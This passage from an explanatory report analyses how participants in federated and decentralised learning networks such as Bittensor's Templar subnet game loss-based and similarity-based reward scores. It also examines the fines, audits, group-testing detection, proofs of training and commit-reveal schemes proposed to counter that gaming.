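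*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* calls this a domino exit. It proves that such cascades can't happen if any change in participation leads to a smaller change in the next round. It also suggests switching automatically to a safer policy when participation falls and suspicious incidents spread. The proof that this works assumes participation recovers under the safer policy. If the safer policy means stricter audits, as the paper suggests it might, it would speed up the exits in the hospital example.

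### Too little or too much enforcement

The same paper builds a wider framework on its distinction between welfare W and the metric M. Its manipulability index is the largest value of the following ratio over all clients and all changes in behaviour:

max(ΔM, 0) / [max(ΔW, 0) + ε]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.1 points, an improvement that adds 10 points to both M and W gives a ratio of 0.99. In the earlier example, the client that trained on the validation set added 10 points to M and 0.5 to W, which gives a ratio of 16.7. A trick that adds 10 points to M and nothing to W gives 100.

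This is a sensible order, but the last figure would be 1,000 if ε were 0.01. The index also treats a trick that damages the model the same as a harmless one. It misses A's second account, because the account changes A's share of the money without changing M. The paper proves that an index of zero rules out metric gaming, but a zero index also means that no client can raise the metric, even by an honest improvement.

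A second measure, the price of gaming, is the fraction of welfare that gaming destroys:

price of gaming = (W when clients are honest − W when some game) / W when clients are honest

The framework defines two thresholds for penalties, and the operator should set the fine between them. The lower threshold is the smallest fine that deters every client from every harmful trick, based on the deterrence condition above. With a smaller fine, some harmful gaming still benefits the client. If the fine exceeds the upper threshold, clients give up even cooperation that would improve the model, because it might look suspicious.

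There may be no range of fines that deters gaming without also discouraging cooperation. Suppose two hospitals could each earn 60 euros by checking each other's labels, but doing so makes their updates more alike and raises their risk of accusation from 1% to 4%. They stop cooperating once the fine exceeds 60/0.03 = 2,000 euros, but deterring A requires a fine of 2,967 euros. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* states that the fine needed to deter gaming never exceeds the fine at which cooperation stops, but its proof doesn't exclude this case. The paper also assumes that harmful gaming is easier to detect than some honest alternative, which wasn't true of the filters in the ACE tests.

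### Choosing whom to audit

A server that can run only a few audits has to choose what to audit. The paper proposes a greedy rule. The server estimates how much gaming each possible audit would prevent, picks the one that would prevent the most, then updates its estimates and repeats. With B audits, each choice closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to the best possible selection, so the rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

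For example, suppose auditing X would prevent 600 euros of losses, and auditing Y or Z would prevent 500 each. Auditing Y would also prevent half of X's 600 euros, and auditing Z would prevent the other half. With two audits, the greedy rule picks X first, then Y or Z, which adds only 200 euros for a total of 800. Auditing Y and Z would have prevented 1,000.

The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an audit never becomes more useful after other audits. Duplicate accounts break this. An audit of A's first account finds ordinary records, and only auditing the second as well reveals that they are copies. The 63% also refers to the server's own estimate of what audits prevent, so if the estimate omits a type of gaming, the rule will send the auditors to the wrong clients. Clients that can predict the ranking may also learn that they are safe from audit, which is a reason to choose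 some targets at random.

### Simulations and a test on clothing images

The paper tested its ideas in a simulated federation where 30% of clients gamed the metric. The baseline used a penalty strength of 0.7 and a metric weighted 60% on public tests and 40% on private tests.

| Setting | Welfare | Participation | Price of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Gaming, baseline | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
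| Gaming, penalty 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.668 |
| Gaming, penalty 1.5 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 0.643 |
| Gaming, public tests only | 0.341 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Gaming, public weight 20% | 0.309 | 0.603 | 0.675 |

Raising the penalty fivefold hardly affected participation, but it recovered less than 4% of the lost welfare. Giving private tests more weight shrank the gap between the metric and welfare from 0.058 to 0.011, but welfare fell. According to the paper, this happened because hidden evaluation weakens the reward clients see for genuine work, and some stop taking part.

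The simulator is too simple to predict how much a real fine would achieve. Each client was permanently honest or gaming, so a penalty couldn't deter any client from gaming. When no clients gamed, welfare, participation and the metric all came to 0.952, which suggests that the simulator ties them closely together.

A more realistic experiment trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST with 30 clients for 40 rounds. The public test contained only classes 0 to 4. In the gaming run, 30% of the clients discarded their images of classes 5 to 9. The paper defined welfare as accuracy on those discarded classes.

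| Test | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public test, classes 0–4 | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Hidden test, classes 5–9 | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Full test, all classes | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The public score rose by 10.4 points while welfare fell by 3.6, a price of gaming of 4%. An operator who looked only at the public score would have mistaken the change for an improvement. If the two hidden tests use the same images, accuracy with gaming was about 91% on new images of classes 0 to 4, so part of the public score came from overfitting.

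The paper's conclusion depends on how it defines welfare. Overall accuracy went up, so by that measure the gaming clients improved the model. The definition makes sense if classes 5 to 9 stand for rare diseases, but less so if all classes matter equally. The experiment also had no payments or fines, so it measured the harm from gaming but did not test a way to prevent it.

In a related test in the paper, the neglected classes carried 60% of the weight in the public metric, and the welfare loss from gaming fell from 5.2 to 2.9 points. About half of that improvement came from a drop in welfare in the honest run, from 89.2% to 88.0%. The drop is probably variation between runs, since honest training shouldn't depend on the metric.

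Another test checked whether audits of a few clients could estimate the harm from gaming. Audits of a quarter of the clients ranked six gaming scenarios by harm almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but audits of half the clients had a correlation of only 0.77. The audits didn't identify which clients had caused the harm, so they couldn't be used to set fines.

The paper also tested deliberate attacks on a model that recognises handwritten characters. One attack cut accuracy on letters from 50.9% to 32.5% under one defence but raised it from 38.2% to 50.2% under another. The price of gaming was therefore negative under the second defence. The paper interprets this as a sign of a poor baseline and advises operators to watch trends instead of relying on a single value.

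### Auditing updates that nobody can see

Secure aggregation hides the evidence an auditor would want, such as which client sent an unusually large update or which two clients sent identical ones. Inspecting the clients' records instead would defeat the purpose of the federation.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) offers a compromise based on group testing. The server puts clients into overlapping groups and sees only each group's combined update. Suppose the groups of clients are {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If only the second group's model does well, clients 2, 4 and 5 are probably honest, and client 1 is the main suspect because it belongs to both groups that did badly.

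The method takes its grouping from an earlier scheme, FedGT, and its scoring from another, Quality Inference (QI). When one group improves the model more than another, QI adds a point to each member of the better group and subtracts a point from each member of the weaker one. Members of a group that fails to improve the model also lose a point. The scores add up over many rounds, and the server uses them to rank clients and identify suspects.

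Xhemrishi and colleagues tested the method with 15 clients over 20 rounds. Attackers trained on labels shifted by one class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were right. A score of 1 means there were no mistakes. The cosine method needs to see individual updates.

| Data | Attackers | QI with groups | FedGT over many rounds | Cosine |
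|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

For contribution scoring, they gave each client a different amount of label noise and checked whether the scores ranked the clients correctly. The rank correlation for QI with groups was 0.94 on IID CIFAR-10, 0.79 on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on skin lesions. Leave-one-out, which needs individual updates, reached 1.00, 0.61 and 0.58. A server can therefore learn a good deal about clients' contributions without seeing individual updates, and with non-IID data it ranks clients at least as well as leave-one-out does.

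The detection results make fines harder to justify. If a server catches all five attackers but also accuses two of the ten honest clients, its F1 score is 0.83, about the same as QI's on non-IID CIFAR-10. At that 20% false-accusation rate, fines large enough to deter a gain of 267 euros a round would cost each honest client about 67 euros a round, more than twice as much as in the first example.

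The attackers also did obvious damage, and none tried to raise its own score. A client that predicts the next update or adds useful synthetic images could improve its groups' performance, which would raise its QI score. Privacy may also weaken over time. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed the groups so that the server can't isolate a client's model within one round. But late in training a client's model barely changes between rounds, so a server that combines groups from consecutive rounds might be able to isolate it.

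### What a proof of training can establish

Another way to audit a client is to make it prove that it did the training. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* mentions research on such proofs as a way to restore some of the checks that privacy removes. In one approach, the client saves intermediate versions of its model, and an auditor repeats a few randomly chosen steps and checks that the results match. This takes less computation than repeating all the training, but the auditor needs the data for those steps. With a zero-knowledge proof, the client can instead prove that its update came from running the agreed program on data with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training.

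A proof of this kind would stop a client from sending a predicted or lengthened update, which a hidden test does not do.

| Manipulation | Does a hidden test stop it? | Does a proof of training stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the validation set | Yes, until scores leak it | No |
| Predicting the next update | No | Yes |
| Lengthening an update | No | Yes |
| Using different data for different tests | No | Yes, if the proofs cover every test |
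| Adding synthetic classes | No | No |
| Registering twice | No | No |

The proof covers the calculation but not the data used in it. A client could correctly train on invented patients, random labels or records that another member already holds, and its proof would still be valid. If the server assigns the training data, it can check that a client used it, but a hospital joins a federation because it has data the server doesn't. A trusted scanner could sign each image to show that it came from a real examination, but the signature wouldn't show that the image's diagnosis was right or that the model could still learn anything from it.

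## What has happened where loss-based scores pay real money?

An operator that supplies the training data can check whether clients used it. Open networks can work this way because their clients usually offer computing power, not private records. Bittensor, which former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded in 2019, is one such network. Fortune (2025) describes it as an adaptation of Bitcoin mining in which fleets of computers compete to do AI work. Bittensor pays participants in a crypto token called TAO.

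Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rule. Clients are called miners, and the participants that score them are called validators. One subnet, Templar, trained language models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, and a live run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval or identification.

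The clients trained on public web text, so this wasn't strictly federated learning, but they sent updates and were paid by score in the same way. Most of the paper's authors worked for Templar, and Steeves is one of the others, so the results come from the system's own developers.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

A validator measures the current model's loss on a random sample of text, applies one client's update with a small step, and measures the loss again:

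score(i) = loss before update i − loss after update i

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the client scores 0.002. Because the text needs no labels, the validator can draw a new sample every round, which makes it much harder for clients to learn the test from their scores. As with own-model accuracy, the validator tests each update separately, so two clients that teach the model the same thing both get full credit.

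Raw scores varied a lot between rounds even when a client changed nothing, and the validators could test only five clients per round. Clients' rankings within a round were more consistent. Gauntlet therefore feeds these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which lets a validator compare clients it tested in different rounds.

Lidin and colleagues simulated three clients to check the ratings. One trained on 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per round, one on 800,000, and one worked from a model that was three steps out of date. The client with more data quickly got the highest rating, and the one with the outdated model got the lowest. None of the simulated clients tried to game the score.

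The validator multiplies each rating by a measure of whether the client used its assigned data. The 15 clients with the highest resulting scores then get equal weight in the combined update, and the others get none. A client ranked sixteenth can still earn tokens, even though its update is left out.

### Copying, duplicate accounts and coasting

Templar's clients publish their updates where every other client can read them, so a client could submit someone else's update as its own. It could also upload one update from several accounts. Each duplicate would earn the full score again under Gauntlet's loss score, whereas under the Shapley value it would take credit from clients with similar data.

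To prevent this, Gauntlet gives each client its own set of text to train on. The validator checks whether the client's update lowers the loss more on that text than on other text. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average:

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × latest result

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest client passes 80% of its tests, its average settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on other text, so the copier passes about half its tests and its average stays near zero. Multiplying the rating by this average removes most of the reward for copying, even if the copied update is good.

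The same check should catch a client that predicts the next update, as in the ACE attack, because the prediction doesn't use the assigned text. No published test of this seems to exist. The check can't measure how much a client trained, because it records only which of two gains was larger.

A client might also earn a good rating and then stop working. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet, lists this as a known problem. If 25 clients take part and the validator tests five at random each round, a client has an 11% chance of going ten rounds without a test. Gauntlet therefore runs checks that need less computation on a larger group, which always includes the current top 15. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the client's copy of the model is close to the validator's. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures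 in a row reduce it by 76%.

### Oversized updates

A longer update raises its sender's cosine score by pulling the combined update towards its own direction. It doesn't raise a Gauntlet score, because the validator tests only the direction of each parameter change (up or down), not its size. But a very large update could still dominate the average and damage the model.

Gauntlet scales every update to the same length before averaging, then moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction of the average. In simulations with only cooperative clients, Lidin and colleagues found that the scaling didn't slow training. They expected honest updates to have similar lengths because all clients draw on the same kind of text. Hospitals with different patients might send honest updates of different lengths.

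### Splitting computing power between accounts

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from every client's score and squares the results before dividing the tokens. This is meant to encourage an owner of ten processors to produce one good update instead of ten weaker ones. If the lowest score is 0, one account that scores 10 gets a weight of 100, while ten accounts that each score 1 get a combined weight of 10.

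Suppose the only other client with a positive score has 10 points, and there are 1,000 tokens to divide.

| What the owner of ten processors does | Score per account | Tokens if pay is proportional | Tokens if scores are squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one account | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Uses ten accounts | 1 | 500 | 91 |
| Uses one account, with diminishing returns | 3 | 231 | 83 |

In the second row, squaring makes ten accounts much less profitable, but only because pooling the processors raised the score tenfold. If pooling raises it only to 3, ten accounts still earn more than one. They break even when the pooled score is about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) that of a single small account. Gauntlet's ratings come from rankings, so there is no particular reason for them to rise in proportion to computing power.

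Squaring also increases the reward for gaming. A client that raises its score by 20%, from 10 to 12, raises its weight by 44%, from 100 to 144. Squaring also wouldn't deter duplicates that cost nothing, since ten copies that each scored 10 would have a combined weight of 1,000. The rule therefore depends on the check for copied updates.

### Remaining weaknesses and the first model

Lidin and colleagues admit that the system may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a client can send one harmful update before its rating falls. For simplicity, they let the validator with the largest stake (the most tokens deposited with the network) publish the official model and the list of the top 15, so clients had to trust that one validator for both.

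The finished model did about as well as one that the developers trained centrally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. On two other tests, the finished model scored 0.5 points lower and 0.3 points higher than the central one. But it may have needed up to two-thirds more data to do so, because the developers could only estimate that the clients had used 100 to 200 billion tokens of text, compared with 120 billion for the central model.

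The loss fell faster than in central training for the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards encouraged clients to process more data or tune their training. That is plausible, but they did not compare it with a run that paid clients equally.

### Covenant-72B

The same developers, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a much larger model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each client was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so only people with access to expensive hardware could take part.

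At least 70 accounts contributed updates. The paper calls this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several accounts, so there could have been fewer than 70 separate owners.

An average of 24.4 clients submitted updates each round, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. The other 7.5, or 31%, were not all trying to cheat, because the developers capped the number of contributors at 20 and kept spare clients ready to replace any that dropped out. The developers say Gauntlet filtered out low-quality updates and suspected copies, but they don't report the number of rejections or penalties.

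The table compares the model with others on three standard tests, before any fine-tuning for chat. INTELLECT-1 was also trained over the internet, but only with approved participants.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet, open to anyone | 1.1 trillion | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet, approved members | 1 trillion | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
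| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | Data centre | 1.4 trillion | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | Data centre | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, though it was trained on little more than half as much text. The developers note that the models also differ in their data and training methods, but the result is strong evidence that anonymous clients can train a large model together without ruining it.

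It is much weaker evidence that the rewards matched contributions. If the clients had sent the same updates, the model would have been identical however the network divided the tokens among them. To test the rewards, the developers would have to remove some clients' updates, continue training from the same point, and compare the change in loss with what those clients earned. They haven't published such a test.

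### Attacks and withheld rewards

Templar's early clients experimented with the system and attacked it. Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, summed up the lesson as "Don't fight your miners" in a discussion reported in TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*. His team decided to design the rewards so that useful work paid best, rather than try to control what clients did.

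According to Learn Bittensor, someone disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem, then strengthened their defences. The account is second-hand and omits the year and whether the attacker earned anything, so the attack may have been sabotage rather than an attempt to earn rewards.

The clearest reported case of gaming involved a score for speed rather than loss. After the 72-billion-parameter run, Templar held Crusades, a contest won by the client whose submitted training code used the processors most efficiently. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that the developers admitted miners "broke" the first version within a day, forcing them to launch a new one, but it doesn't explain how. The episode suggests that paid, anonymous clients find weaknesses quickly, but a speed contest has different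 weaknesses from a loss score. There seems to be no detailed first-hand account of anyone profiting by gaming Gauntlet's loss score.

Bittensor subnets can also withhold tokens from clients, a practice known as miner burn. Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn* explains that a subnet that does this loses part of its own token income, which gives it a reason to pay clients for real work. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that Templar withheld 50% of client rewards during the 72-billion-parameter run. During Crusades, a contest held between runs, it withheld 95% because it had no full model to train and paid only the contest's leader. Only the 100% rate, which applied if Templar detected gaming, was a punishment.

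The leader was earning about $5,000 a day. If that was all of the remaining 5%, the subnet was withholding about $95,000 a day. Cutting off all rewards avoids having to collect a fine from an anonymous client, but an honest leader would also lose its pay if someone else's exploit triggered the cut.

### Pay that depends on more than the score

Even an accurate score can't guarantee a stable income when the reward is a token. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over token payments and sales (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). Dare, of Covenant AI, accused Bittensor co-founder Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets and pressuring it by selling tokens. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings because the subnets weren't running and were withholding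 nearly all rewards. He also said that such sales affect a subnet's payments the same way anyone else's trades do.

TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. According to Learn Bittensor, Templar's top clients had been earning up to 28 TAO a day. The income of a client earning that much would have fallen by about $1,500 a day, even if its score stayed the same.

High costs had already weakened clients' incentive to improve. The developers said that token prices and the cost of B200 processors had left clients in the last run little room to optimise, and that performance had stopped improving compared with smaller runs.

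Steeves rebuilt the subnet within days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* describes a contest in which clients submit complete models. The client whose model has the lowest loss on 10,000 samples receives all the rewards until another model beats it. This avoids splitting the credit for a joint model, but a tiny difference in loss can decide who gets everything. If the gap between two models' losses varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.001, so a challenger could win by luck unless the subnet requires a larger margin.

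### Do Bittensor's rewards follow performance?

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025, using records from more than 121,000 accounts. They measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with performance in each subnet. The table gives the typical ranges of these correlations.

| Role | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
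|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0 |
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in performance account for only 9% of the variation in clients' rewards. Lui and Sun conclude that stake largely determines rewards and that the network should pay more for performance.

The evidence for clients is less clear than that conclusion suggests. A client that earns a lot and leaves its tokens on deposit will have a large stake, so high rewards could cause large stakes rather than result from them. Lui and Sun themselves describe a system that pays clients in proportion to the scores validators give them. Their measure of performance is also a trust score from the validators that reflects how far they agree about a client, so it will be wrong if all the validators make the same mistake.

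Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. The data cover many kinds of task and end just before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens between subnets, so they can't show whether Templar's rewards followed its loss scores.

They also found that a few accounts held most of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of it, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts would have had to collude to gain a majority. Bittensor combines validators' scores using a median weighted by stake, so a group with more than half of the stake can control the result even if the scoring rule is good.

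### Validators who copy each other's scores

Bittensor pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. This creates the same problem as scoring clients by similarity, because a validator can copy the consensus without testing anything. Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, reported in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that some validators were doing this and earning at least as much as honest ones. Copied scores can earn more because they lack the random error of a real test.

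Under the proposed remedy, called commit-reveal, each validator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its scores, which hides the scores but prevents the validator from changing them later. The validator reveals the scores after a deadline, so copiers have access only to old scores.

Opentensor simulated the remedy with historical data from 30 subnets, adding a copier with 5% of the stake and testing delays of up to about a day. It compared the copier's reward per token of stake with the median validator's. A long enough delay reduced the copier's reward below the median on 20 subnets, but the copier still earned more on the other 10.

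Even on the 20 subnets where the delay worked, copying paid more than lending stake to an honest validator, the obvious alternative for a token holder who doesn't want to test clients. The validator keeps 18% of the reward by default, so if the median validator earns 100 tokens, the lender gets 82. The copier still earned about 95 on the subnets where copying paid worst. The paper therefore predicts that copiers will persist on all 30 subnets.

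Old scores are useful to a copier when clients' performance changes slowly. Gauntlet's ratings might have this weakness, since they are designed to give stable rankings from noisy tests. Longer delays would make the copied scores less accurate, but good new clients would also take longer to be recognized, and the network might remove them before their scores could rise.

Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* describes a later version, planned for December 2024, that encrypts the scores until the delay ends. The setting was off by default, so each subnet's owner had to enable it. Opentensor also suggests occasionally giving validators work whose correct score is already known and penalising those who score it incorrectly, but leaves this to future research.

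### How consortia of known firms differ

The members of a consortium such as the drug-discovery project MELLODDY know one another, so duplicate accounts are a much smaller threat there than on Bittensor.

But Gauntlet's main defence against copying wouldn't work there, because the firms train on private data that the server can't assign or test. New test data also cost much more when each label requires a laboratory experiment.
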